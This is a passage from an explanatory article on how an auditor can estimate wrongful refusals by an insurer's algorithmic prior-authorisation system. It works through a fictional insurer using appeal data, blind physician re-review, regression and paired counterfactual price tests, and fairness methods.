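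That last figure covers only refusals that somebody appealed, but *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, a trade group for providers of care to older people, treats it as a measure of how often contractors' algorithms get decisions wrong. If patients appealed 18 per cent of naviHealth's refusals, the reversals would amount to 17.5 per cent of its refusals and about 2.4 per cent of all its decisions. The unappealed refusals may have been wrong more or less often than the appealed ones.

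The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that the inspector general had not given the reasons for the refusals. As Connole reports, AHIP said some could be administrative, for example because a provider was outside the plan's network. It also said insurers often reverse a refusal because the provider has sent information missing from the original request.

A patient may have qualified even though the insurer's file did not show it. In that case the refusal was wrong, but it may have been correct given the evidence the insurer had. Missing paperwork does not always justify a refusal, however. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) found that insurers had refused some requests for lack of documents when the medical records already in the file were sufficient.

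KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another explanation. If a private Medicare plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. An insurer may therefore reverse a refusal it still thinks was right. Figures for 2025 in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) fit this explanation. Large private Medicare insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals across all services, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace, where upheld refusals do not automatically go to an independent reviewer.

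Automatic review cannot fully explain the 95 per cent, though, because it also applies to inpatient rehabilitation. There, the same 19 insurers reversed only 43 per cent of appealed refusals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Individual insurers ranged from 14 to 86 per cent. Insurers may fight harder over rehabilitation stays, which cost more, or the nursing-facility refusals may have been less justified.

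Yaver wants insurers to record why they reversed each refusal. An auditor can work out the reasons afterwards by sorting reversals according to whether new evidence arrived, and asking doctors whether the original file was already enough to justify approval.

### From appeals to a range

The fictional insurer also refuses 12 per cent of requests, so suppose that its patients appeal and win at the nursing-facility rates. They would appeal 2,160 of the 12,000 refusals and win 2,052 of those appeals. Assume for now that the reversed refusals were wrong and the upheld ones were right. Nobody has looked at the other 9,840. If *w* is the share of those that were wrong, then

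share of all refusals that were wrong = (2,052 + *w* × 9,840) ÷ 12,000.

The answer ranges from 17.1 per cent if none of the unappealed refusals was wrong (*w* = 0) to 99.1 per cent if all of them were (*w* = 1). The rates for inpatient rehabilitation, where patients appealed 31 per cent of refusals and won 43 per cent of the appeals, would give a range of 13 to 82 per cent.

The range is wide, but it is already bad news for the insurer. Its pass mark allows 600 wrongful refusals, and it has reversed 2,052. To meet the pass mark by pointing to missing documents, it would have to show that at least 1,452 of those reversals depended on information it did not have at the time, and all 9,840 unappealed refusals would have to be right.

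### Re-reviewing the refusals nobody appealed

To narrow the range, the auditor draws 400 of the 9,840 unappealed refusals at random and gives them to doctors from outside the insurer. The doctors see each file as it stood on the day of the request, without the score, the decision or the letter. The auditor mixes in some approved cases so the doctors cannot assume every patient was refused.

Suppose they find that 120 of the 400 stays met the criteria, which is 30 per cent. For a random sample of *n* cases, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

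1.96 × √(*w* × (1 − *w*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

About 95 in 100 samples of this size would give a range that includes the true share. Thirty per cent of 9,840 is 2,952, and adding the 2,052 reversals gives about 5,000 wrongful refusals, or 42 per cent of the total. With the margin of error, the range is 38 to 45 per cent instead of 17 to 99. The 120 patients are owed a new decision whatever the final estimate is.

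| Unappealed refusals sampled | Margin of error | Estimated wrongful refusals in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 4,100 to 5,900 |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 4,600 to 5,400 |
| 1,600 | 2.2 points | 4,800 to 5,200 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes on a file, 400 cases take 200 hours of their time and 1,600 take 800. The insurer's size hardly matters, since 400 cases drawn from a million refusals would give almost the same margin.

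Four hundred cases are enough here because even the bottom of the range is far above the highest error rate that would pass. The auditor would need a larger sample for an insurer that made fewer mistakes. If the doctors found only 16 wrongful refusals in 400, or 4 per cent, the true share could still be about 6 per cent, and the auditor could not pass the insurer.

Missing files can make the estimated error rate less reliable than a small sample would. Suppose the insurer cannot find 40 of the 400 files, and the doctors judge 108 of the other 360 refusals to be wrong. That is still 30 per cent of the files reviewed, but the rate for all 400 could be as low as 27 per cent (108 refusals) if every missing refusal was right, or as high as 37 per cent (148 refusals) if every one was wrong. The auditor should report that range, because reporting only the 30 per cent would give the insurer a reason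 to lose the files that would embarrass it most.

The HHS inspector general's office used this method in its 2022 review. It drew a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and 247 cases were suitable for review. It estimated that 13.3 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 per cent. In one such case, an insurer refused inpatient rehabilitation to a 67-year-old stroke patient who needed it because difficulty swallowing created a high risk of pneumonia. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these mistaken refusals within three months.

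The inspector general had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75 per cent of appealed refusals between 2014 and 2016. That figure comes from different years and includes refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. Even so, the gap between 75 and 13 per cent suggests that an auditor who applied an overturn rate to every refusal could greatly overestimate how many were wrong.

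The reviewers in the 2022 review knew that every case was a refusal, and the files contained the insurer's reasons, which could have swayed them in either direction. The procedure also favoured the insurers. When a physician judged the care unnecessary, the refusal normally counted as correct, but when a physician judged it necessary, a panel of three had to agree. The true rate may therefore have been higher than 13 per cent. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general now plans an in-depth review of sampled files on care after a hospital stay, which could help show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

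HHS OIG also sampled proportionally fewer cases from the insurers with the most refusals, to spare them paperwork. Fifty cases represented about 5,200 refusals at the two largest insurers, and 120 cases represented about 2,500 at the nine smallest. Each case from the largest insurers therefore had to count about five times as much as a case from the smallest. An auditor can use the same technique to examine more of the expensive stays, which will also help test whether price causes the refusals.

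### When reviewers disagree

Doctors often disagree with one another. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* compared the ratings that 30 physicians gave to the same 319 cases of possible harm from medical care. It measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 30 physicians scored 0.28 overall, and one pair scored slightly below zero. If two doctors each judged 30 per cent of the insurer's refusals to be wrong, they would agree on 58 per cent of cases by chance, and on only about 70 per cent with a kappa of 0.28. Applying written coverage criteria may be easier than rating harm, so the auditor should measure agreement on the insurer's own cases.

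Reviewers' mistakes can push the estimate in one direction as well as making it less certain. Suppose each doctor misjudges 10 per cent of cases, whether or not the stay qualified. If every refusal were correct, the doctor would still call 10 per cent of them wrong, and a perfect system would fail its 5 per cent pass mark. If *s* is the share of refusals that doctors judge wrong and *e* is the rate at which they make mistakes, then

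true share = (*s* − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*).

With *s* at 30 per cent and *e* at 10 per cent, the true share of wrongful refusals among the unappealed cases is 25 per cent, and the insurer's total of wrongful refusals falls from about 5,000 to 4,500. If the doctors misjudge 20 per cent of cases, the true share falls to 17 per cent and the total to about 3,700, or 31 per cent of all refusals. The insurer fails either way, but uncertainty about the reviewers affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

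The auditor cannot measure *e* directly but can estimate it by having two doctors judge each case. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the cases, which is 18 per cent when *e* is 10 per cent. A majority vote among three such doctors would be wrong in only about 3 per cent of cases.

The assumption that reviewers make errors independently is a strong one. Doctors who all work for rehabilitation hospitals may share a generous view of who needs rehabilitation, and so agree with one another while making the same mistakes. The auditor should recruit reviewers from different kinds of employer and publish the estimate with and without the correction. Listing separately the cases in which reasonable doctors differ also helps, because the criteria may be too vague.

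### Checking the approvals

The auditor should sample approvals in the same way. If 20 out of 400 approved stays fail the criteria, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a margin of about 2 points. Across 88,000 approvals, that means 4,400 wrongful approvals, give or take 1,900. Even with these and the 5,000 wrongful refusals, the insurer could truthfully advertise that about 91 per cent of its decisions are right.

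Insurers are right that approving unnecessary care can be expensive. Snowbeck (2026) reports in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* that AHIP cited an older inspector general's estimate that traditional Medicare paid $5.7 billion in 2013 for inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary. This is a good argument for checking requests, but it does not show that private plans refused the right ones.

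Blinding is harder for approvals. An approved patient's file soon fills with weeks of therapy notes, so a doctor who saw the whole file would know what the insurer had decided and how the patient fared. This is another reason to cut every file off at the date of the request. The doctors must still rely on requests written by hospitals, which want them approved. If a hospital describes patients as sicker than they are, the doctors will repeat the insurer's mistake. The auditor can check for this after the doctors have recorded their judgements, by comparing the request with the nurses' notes from the first days of the stay.

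### Comparing contractors and periods

People often compare refusal rates because they are much cheaper to collect than doctors' opinions. In the inspector general's nursing-facility figures, naviHealth refused 14 per cent of requests, insurers that made their own decisions 11 per cent, and other contractors 9 per cent. LeadingAge adds that for-profit plans refused 13 per cent and non-profit plans 8 per cent. These differences are a good reason to investigate, but they may partly reflect differences between the patients.

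HHS OIG found that 40 per cent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes were refused, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. At those rates, a contractor would refuse 12 per cent of requests overall if nursing-home residents made up 3 per cent of them, and 14 per cent if they made up 10 per cent. A different mix of patients could therefore produce naviHealth's higher refusal rate even if it treated each group as other contractors did. HHS OIG has recommended that Medicare collect data on individual requests, which would help show whether patient mix explains the difference.

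A lower refusal rate doesn't prove that a contractor makes better decisions, because it may be approving stays that don't qualify. An insurer could compare its contractors fairly by assigning them requests at random and having doctors conduct a blind review of a sample from each. If 10 per cent of all requests failed the criteria, a contractor that refused 14 per cent would have wrongly refused at least 4 of every 100 requests.

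Before-and-after comparisons have a similar weakness. Suppose the insurer refused 8 per cent of requests in the year before it introduced the model and 12 per cent in the year after. The model may have caused the increase, but hospitals may also have started sending weaker requests. Regions that adopted the model later can help separate these effects. If their refusal rate rose from 8 to 10 per cent over the same period, before they had the model, then the model probably accounts for about two of the four points, provided that nothing else changed in only one set of regions. This still doesn't show whether the extra refusals were wrong, because the nurses may previously have approved too much. To find out, the doctors need to review cases from both periods, mixed together and with the dates removed.

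Changes in which treatments need approval can also distort the figures. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an advocacy group for private Medicare plans, points out that the inspector general's data are from 2024 and that the plans have since dropped more than 15 per cent of their prior authorisations. This makes later refusal rates hard to compare with earlier ones. If the fictional insurer stopped requiring approval for 15,000 stays that it had always approved, its refusal rate would rise from 12 to 14 per cent, even though it still refused the same 12,000 patients. KFF describes the same effect when insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. The auditor should therefore compare the number of refusals per thousand customers as well as the percentage of requests refused.

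## Testing whether cost is driving the decisions

The insurer wrongly refuses an estimated 5,000 patients a year, according to the blind re-review. If these mistakes are equally common for cheap and expensive treatments, the likely cause is carelessness or poor data, but if they mainly affect expensive treatments, cost is the obvious suspect. The auditor can look for that pattern in past decisions, then test whether cost affects them by changing the price on a request and seeing whether the decision changes.

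### Comparing equally qualified patients

Suppose the auditor takes a random sample of stays that the doctors judged to qualify and splits it at the median price. The insurer refused 22 of the 1,000 cheaper stays and 90 of the 1,000 more expensive ones. The gap is 6.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.0 points, and the insurer's pass mark is a gap of no more than 2 points.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend three possible verdicts for a test like this. A company passes if the whole range of plausible values for the gap lies within the tolerance, and fails if the whole range lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is insufficient information. The insurer's range is 4.8 to 8.8 points, so it fails. If the measured gap had been 1 point with the same margin of error, the true gap could have been as large as 3 points, and the auditor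 would have needed more cases before passing the insurer. Under an ordinary significance test, the insurer would have passed in that situation, because the starting assumption is that there is no gap unless the data show one, which means a company could pass by supplying very little data.

The costlier patients may also differ from the cheaper ones in how clearly they qualify. A logistic regression allows for this by estimating the effects of need and price together:

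log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × need + *c* × price

Here *p* is the probability that the insurer refuses the request, and *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of refusal. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps *p* between 0 and 1. "Need" is the doctors' score out of 10 for how clearly the patient meets the criteria, and "price" is the cost of the stay in thousands of dollars. The constant *a* sets the general level of refusals. The coefficient *b* is the change in the log-odds for each extra point of need, and it should be negative. The coefficient *c* is the change in the log-odds for each extra $1,000 when need stays the same, and it should be zero if the insurer decides by the criteria alone.

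Statistical software finds the values that fit the logged decisions best. Suppose they are *a* = 0.25, *b* = −0.8 and *c* = 0.08.

| Need score | Price of the stay | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $20,000 | 5.0 per cent |
| 6 | $30,000 | 10.4 per cent |
| 7 | $30,000 | 5.0 per cent |

An extra $10,000 in cost doubles the risk of refusal for an equally qualified patient, and one more point of need cancels the increase. Dividing the need coefficient (0.8) by the cost coefficient (0.08 per $1,000) gives 10, so the system acts as if a point of need were worth $10,000.

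That ratio can be unreliable. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that its standard error is undefined when the cost coefficient is the divisor, because the true coefficient could be arbitrarily close to zero. An insurer that kept its promise would have a price coefficient near zero, so its estimated dollars per point could take almost any value. If the system clearly responds to need, the auditor can invert the ratio and report that each extra $1,000 cancels 0.1 points of need.

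The usual margins of error for *b* and *c* can also be wrong. They are calculated as if each decision contained random noise, but most software gives the same answer every time it gets the same request. The regression still predicts some decisions wrongly because it is simpler than the software. Huang and Hooker examined price quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois and found that the usual standard errors could be wrong by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction. Huang and Hooker instead use a robust formula, which most statistical packages include.

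After controlling for risk, Huang and Hooker estimated that drivers in areas with mostly minority residents paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in comparable white areas. All 34 insurers failed that test. The quotes were all for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, and the analysis used each area's racial make-up in place of customers' own race. They therefore present the results as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any insurer.

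The auditor should run the regression on the software's recommendations and again on the final decisions. If price matters much more in the final decisions, the nurses or their managers are probably adding to the problem, and a new model would not fix it.

### Which factors to hold constant

Adding everything in the log to the regression can hide the effect the auditor is looking for. The price of a stay is roughly the number of days multiplied by the hospital's daily rate. If the regression also controls for days, it compares only stays of equal length, which removes most of the differences in price. The insurer could be refusing every long stay because long stays are expensive, and the price coefficient would barely show it.

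*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this included-variable bias. Its legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that compared only employees with diplomas could have made the company look fair, even though the diploma rule was the problem.

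Leaving out a factor that properly affects the decision causes the opposite problem, omitted-variable bias. Jung and colleagues address both problems by using all the available information to estimate how strong each case was, then controlling only for that estimate. They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they believe is armed, so the researchers estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon and compared people with the same estimate.

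Before any adjustment, the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. A regression that controlled for everything the officers had recorded reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Among people equally likely to be armed, the ratio was about 2. That regression understated the disparity because it controlled for details such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but were a poor guide to who had a weapon.

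The insurer's auditor would use the request, including the length of the stay, to estimate the probability that the stay qualifies, and put only that probability and the price into the regression. The length would then count only as far as it helps predict whether the patient meets the criteria. The auditor already has the doctors' judgements on refused stays, whereas Jung and colleagues could not know whether people the police had not frisked were armed.

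Some relevant facts never reach the file. A hospital nurse may have said by phone that a patient was too confused to take part in therapy, which would be a proper reason to refuse. Jung and colleagues tested how much a hidden factor like this could affect their findings on racial disparities in frisks. The disparities remained even when they assumed that the factor could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

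A rough version of this check is easy to do for the insurer. Suppose confusion triples the chance of refusal and affects 60 per cent of the costlier patients but only 20 per cent of the cheaper ones. Refusals would then be about 1.6 times as common among the costlier patients, since (1 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 1.6. The insurer refused them about four times as often. Allowing for confusion at these rates reduces the gap from 6.8 points to about 3.5, which still fails. The gap would fall below 2 points if every costlier patient were confused and no cheaper patient were, but doctors are unlikely to believe that.

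### What values would explain the decisions

Economists have long worked backwards from an organisation's decisions to the rule it seems to follow. McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developed a method for finding a rule that an organisation behaves "as if" it were following. In a second paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the California Division of Highways' choice of freeway routes.

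The same approach can show that an organisation is more generous than it says. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, weighs cost openly. When *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* was published, NICE said it would normally pay £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health. The paper's logistic regression on past decisions suggested that a treatment costing about £40,000 per such year had an even chance of rejection, and that one costing £52,000 still had a one in four chance of approval. NICE may have used a higher limit than it stated, or it may have given weight to factors the regression did not include. The insurer promised to ignore price, so any clear effect of price on its decisions is a problem.

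Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, take this further by asking why a policy favours some people over others. A policy might give priority to poor families because it values them more or because they gain more from the help. To separate these explanations, the method first estimates how much each household would benefit. It then looks for values that would make the policy's ranking sensible, using this equation:

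value of helping a household = weight on that household × (value of the expected improvements + a fixed value for giving help at all)

The researchers tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. The government had chosen at random which of 506 villages would join first, so the researchers could compare villages that had joined with those still waiting. They estimated the effects on household spending, children's sick days and missed school, and then examined how the programme had ranked 7,767 households.

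VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a plain-language account by the same researchers, reports that the programme ranked indigenous households about 60 per cent higher than similar households. Indigenous households also gained much more from the money, and after allowing for this, the researchers found that the programme gave them about 17 per cent less weight than others. This result depended on how they measured gains. When they used pesos instead of percentages, the programme gave indigenous households more weight than others, though the difference was much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. It is fairly safe to conclude that larger benefits explain much of the priority, but not that the programme disfavoured indigenous people.

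PROGRESA's policy documents listed children's health and education as goals alongside reducing poverty. The estimates attribute about 45 per cent of the programme's implied value to higher household spending and less than 1 per cent to health and schooling. The weights on health and schooling were imprecise, and they measure only how far the policy's values differed from the parents' own. If the government had cared about children's health exactly as much as their parents did, that weight would have been zero, so an auditor can't conclude from these estimates that the government ignored two of its stated goals.

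### Why several objectives can fit the same decisions

Suppose the regression is right and the insurer refuses expensive patients more often than equally qualified cheap ones. At least three objectives could produce the same list of refusals. The insurer may just want to save money. It may be trying to help as many people as possible with a fixed budget, since $40,000 could pay for one long stay or four short ones. Or its doctors may believe that therapy does little good after the second week, so the rest of a long stay is wasted.

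Björkegren and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty because PROGRESA paid almost every household in their sample nearly the same amount. They note that the method needs adjusting when some people cost more to help than others, as the insurer's patients do. The method also needs good estimates of who benefits. The PROGRESA estimates used 6,784 households in a randomised programme, and the 200 random approvals suggested earlier for the insurer would be far too few for such detailed estimates.

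The method also needs characteristics that affect how much people benefit but that the policy has no reason to reward in themselves. For PROGRESA, the researchers used household make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without such characteristics, auditors cannot tell whether a policy gives priority to a group for its own sake or because of how much the group benefits.

Unmeasured need can mislead even a careful analyst. Björkegren and colleagues describe a policymaker who wants to help needy families. These families spend more of a grant on food, so if nobody has measured need, an analyst using the method might wrongly conclude that the policymaker cares about food rather than need.

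For the insurer, unmeasured need could bias the result in either direction. If some patients are more disabled than their files show, their stays will probably cost more, and nurses who know about the disability will tend to approve them. This would make the system look less sensitive to price than it is. Other patients may be too ill for daily therapy. Their stays would also be expensive, but correctly refusing them would make the system look more sensitive to price than it is. The auditor may not know which group is larger.

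The auditor can find that the insurer broke its promise without establishing why. Stretching a budget to help more people would break the promise just as saving money would. The motive matters to the board when it decides what to change, and to anyone considering whether to accuse an executive of greed.

### Changing one detail at a time

An experiment can settle what the log cannot. In a counterfactual test, the auditor takes a request, changes one feature, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. Hidden differences between patients cannot explain the result, because both versions describe the same patient. (A counterfactual explanation has a similar name but a different purpose, which is to tell a refused person what would have changed the decision.)

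The auditor needs to test both changes that should affect the decision under the criteria and changes that should not. A system that refused people at random would show no bias against expensive patients, but its decisions would also not depend on how ill they were.

| Change to the request | Result the criteria require | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's daily rate rises from $900 to $1,500 | No change | Price counts against the patient |
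| The patient's home postcode moves to a poorer area, equally far from the hospital | No change | The software uses postcode to predict spending |
| The patient can no longer stand without help, and could before | Approval more likely | The software ignores need, or treats it as a cost |
| The patient can no longer take part in daily therapy | Refusal more likely | The software does not check an important criterion |

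The test on standing may be the most revealing for this insurer. A patient who cannot stand will usually need a longer stay, so a model that predicts cost may refuse such patients more often, even though their need is greater. Before the auditor runs the test, doctors should write down which way each change ought to move the decision, because being sicker does not always strengthen a request.

The auditor builds the pairs by drawing real requests at random from the log and making two copies of each, one with the low daily rate and one with the high rate. Using only requests close to the cut-off would produce more changed decisions, but it would exaggerate how much price affects decisions about patients in general.

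The auditor fixes the number of pairs in advance. If *s* is the share of pairs in which the decision is likely to change in either direction, and *d* is the smallest net effect the auditor wants to detect, then

number of pairs ≈ 7.85 × *s* ÷ *d*²

If a pilot run suggests that a tenth of pairs will change, the test needs about 870 pairs (7.85 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03²) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a net effect of 3 percentage points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so a thousand is a sensible number.

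The auditor should run the pairs through the same version of the system that decides real requests, with its usual cut-off and data-preparation software. Huang and Hooker advise submitting all the test cases within a short period and recording the version each time, because the company might update the software halfway through. If the low-price requests went in on Monday and the high-price ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of price. The auditor also has to agree with the insurer on how to remove the test requests afterwards, so that nobody pays for a stay that never happened.

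Some systems, especially those that use language models, give different answers to the same request. The auditor can measure this by submitting pairs of identical requests. If 5 per cent of these pairs get different decisions, about 50 of the 1,000 price pairs could also get different decisions for reasons unrelated to price. Running each version several times and comparing the approval rates reduces this noise, but the auditor should still count five runs of one request as one patient.

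### Reading the results of 1,000 pairs

Suppose the insurer's system gives these results.

| | Approved at the high price | Refused at the high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved at the low price** | 790 | 110 |
| **Refused at the low price** | 20 | 80 |

In 870 pairs, price made no difference. In 110, the system approved the patient only at the low price, and in 20 only at the high price. Raising the price therefore increased refusals by (110 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 9 percentage points, from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

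McNemar's test checks whether a difference like this could be chance. It ignores the pairs that did not change. If price had no overall effect, each of the other 130 pairs would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss, and about 65 would go each way. The test statistic is

(110 − 20)² ÷ (110 + 20) = 8,100 ÷ 130 ≈ 62.3.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 62.3 or more less than once in a trillion tests. The margin of error on the 9-point effect is about 2.2 points, so the true effect for the insurer's requests is probably between 6.8 and 11.2 points. If the auditor had set the same 2-point pass mark for this test, the insurer would clearly have failed.

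The pairs also reveal mistakes without help from doctors. The daily rate is not one of the criteria a patient must meet, so in each of the 130 pairs where the decision changed, one of the two decisions must be wrong.

If the software always gives the same answer to the same request, the 20 pairs that went the other way are also effects of price rather than noise. They may seem odd in a model that penalises cost. Perhaps the model learned that hospitals with high daily rates send patients home sooner, so it predicts a cheaper stay for some patients when the rate is higher. The auditor should read these cases.

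The 9-point effect comes from raising the daily rate from $900 to $1,500. Rates at most real hospitals may differ by much less, so the result does not mean that price causes 9,000 refusals a year. The test also covers only the software, and nurses might reverse some of its price-based refusals or add more of their own. To include them, the auditor would have to send the two versions of each request to different nurses, since a nurse who saw both would notice.

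### From field studies to software

Paired testing comes from field studies of discrimination. Since the 1960s, researchers have sent pairs of people who differ mainly in race to ask about the same job or flat, and recorded who got an offer. Later studies used written applications, which are easier to match. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. CVs with typically white names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

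Two actors may behave differently, and an employer who receives two identical CVs may become suspicious. Neither problem arises when testing software, so an auditor can test thousands of exact pairs in an afternoon.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) applied the idea to every decision a system makes. The audit scores each candidate twice, the second time after setting sex, race and age to the values of a favoured group. If the second score falls on the other side of the cut-off, the audit flags the decision. A rejected candidate who would have advanced on the second score counts as harmed.

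Despite the title, neither of the two datasets contains hiring decisions. One consists of US census records, with an income above $50,000 used as a proxy for success, and the other concerns predictions of reoffending. Barach trained the scoring models on this data and gave them access to sex, race or age, so they were almost certain to use those attributes. The study therefore tests the audit method and does not provide evidence about real employers.

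On 14,653 census records, 8.0 per cent of the decisions changed, but only 0.9 per cent of the candidates were harmed. The other changes, about 7 per cent of decisions, must have involved people who advanced at first but would have failed on the second score. That is surprising, because treating everyone as a member of the favoured group should rarely make anyone lose a place. The baseline may not have worked as Barach describes, at least for age.

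Barach reports that reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest change in score would find 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent if reviewers picked people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group. The method can do better than this, because the audit already has both scores for every candidate and can list everyone who was rejected on one and advanced on the other. Reviewers could then find all the harmed candidates by looking at 0.9 per cent of the decisions.

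Barach also tried ranking decisions by how much of the score came from sex, race and age. This ranking was worse than chance at finding the decisions that changed, because it ignored how close each candidate was to the cut-off. In the insurer's system, price might likewise account for much of a patient's score even though the decision would have been the same at any price.

### When changing one field is not enough

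A test case can be so unrealistic that the result means little. If the auditor gives a small rural hospital the daily rate of a famous specialist centre, that combination may not appear in the model's training data, and the auditor may learn nothing from the response about how the model treats real patients. The auditor should keep each rate within the range that similar hospitals charge. To check whether the test requests are realistic, the auditor can mix them with real ones and ask experienced nurses to pick out the fakes. If the nurses usually can, the auditor needs better test cases.

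Information about price can also remain elsewhere in the request. Suppose the auditor changes the daily rate but leaves the hospital's name, and the model has learned which hospitals are expensive. The decisions might hardly change even though cost drives them. Barach had a similar problem with the census records. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 8 per cent of men's to 45 per cent, still far below the 80 per cent that the four-fifths rule requires. Education and working hours were also correlated with sex, and the audit had not changed them.

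A large effect in a price test is therefore strong evidence that price matters, but a small effect is only weak evidence that it does not. The auditor is more likely to detect the influence of cost by changing several clues to price together, such as the daily rate, the hospital's name and its postcode, but this will not show which clue the model used. If the hospitals also differ in quality, the test may not even show that cost was the reason the decision changed.

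Some features cannot change on their own. The auditor cannot double only the total price or only the number of days without also changing the daily rate. A patient who can no longer stand would have different therapy notes, and perhaps different medicines. If the auditor changes only the box marked "mobility", the file contradicts itself, and the software may be reacting to the contradiction. A doctor can rewrite the whole file for fewer patients, which makes the test slower but more believable.

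The auditor can sometimes use real events instead of invented files. If a hospital raises its daily rate by 30 per cent on 1 January and nothing else changes there, the auditor can use hospitals that kept their rates as the comparison group, in the same way as the regions that adopted the model later. The result then includes the nurses' decisions.

### Counterfactual fairness

Changing one field tests only whether the software uses that field. Suppose the auditor changes a patient's postcode from a poor area to a rich one and the decision stays the same. The software may still treat her worse because of where she lives, since the test leaves her medical history unchanged. If she had always lived in the rich area, she might have seen more doctors, been diagnosed earlier and had a different record of past spending.

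Causal definitions of counterfactual fairness take these consequences into account. Under the definition that Kareem and Çeliktaş attribute to Kusner and colleagues, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and had everything that follows from group membership also changed. A later version separates acceptable routes of influence from unacceptable ones. For example, an insurer might allow living in a poor area to influence a decision through the patient's health, which affects whether she meets the criteria, but not through her past spending, which affects the predicted cost.

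To apply either version, the auditor needs a diagram of what causes what. The auditor cannot get this from the log, which shows that patients from poor areas have lower past spending, but not how much of the difference comes from poverty, better health or the distance to a clinic. The auditor has to assume that the diagram is correct and that no important cause is missing from it.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested how much the diagram matters using simulated credit applicants, with discrimination against women built into the data. With the correct diagram, they estimated that the forbidden route changed 43 per cent of decisions. When they left out the direct link between sex and the decision, the estimate fell to about 1 per cent. The 43 per cent looks too high, because the simulated lender approved 45 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, and the penalty should not have changed many more decisions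 than that 29-point gap. Even so, the drop to 1 per cent shows that leaving one link out of the diagram can make the method miss discrimination.

A hidden cause affected the method less. The researchers added an unmeasured factor and gradually made it stronger. Even when the factor was strongest, the lower estimate was about 21 per cent, well above their limit of 5 per cent. But they had chosen the form of the factor themselves, and a real one might behave differently.

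The simple price test is usually the better starting point for checking the insurer's promise to decide by the criteria alone, because it needs no theory of how poverty affects health. A causal analysis is worth the extra assumptions when the auditor suspects that the software treats a group unfairly through the group's medical or spending history. Kareem and Çeliktaş want the organisation to commit to a causal diagram before it uses the system, so that it cannot redraw the diagram to suit the results. But an insurer that draws its own diagram could mark past spending as an acceptable influence. The auditor should instead base the acceptable influences on the coverage criteria, which do not mention past spending.

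## What explanation tools can and cannot show

Explanation software can chart which features of a request counted for and against approval, even when nobody understands the model. An executive who cannot explain a refusal may therefore still be able to produce such a chart. The chart can help an auditor decide what to test, but it cannot show that the refusal was justified, and the insurer can change it a great deal by changing the software's settings.

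### Dividing a prediction among its features

The table lists four common tools. An auditor can use all of them by submitting requests to the model and reading its outputs, without access to its internal workings.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | One request and a reference group of other requests | A share of the credit or blame for each feature |
| LIME | One request and thousands of altered copies of it | A simple formula that imitates the model for similar requests |
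| Partial dependence plot | Many requests | A curve of the model's average output at each value of one feature |
| Counterfactual explanation | One request and the decision the person wanted | A small change to the request that would have produced that decision |

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a feature attribution method, meaning it divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

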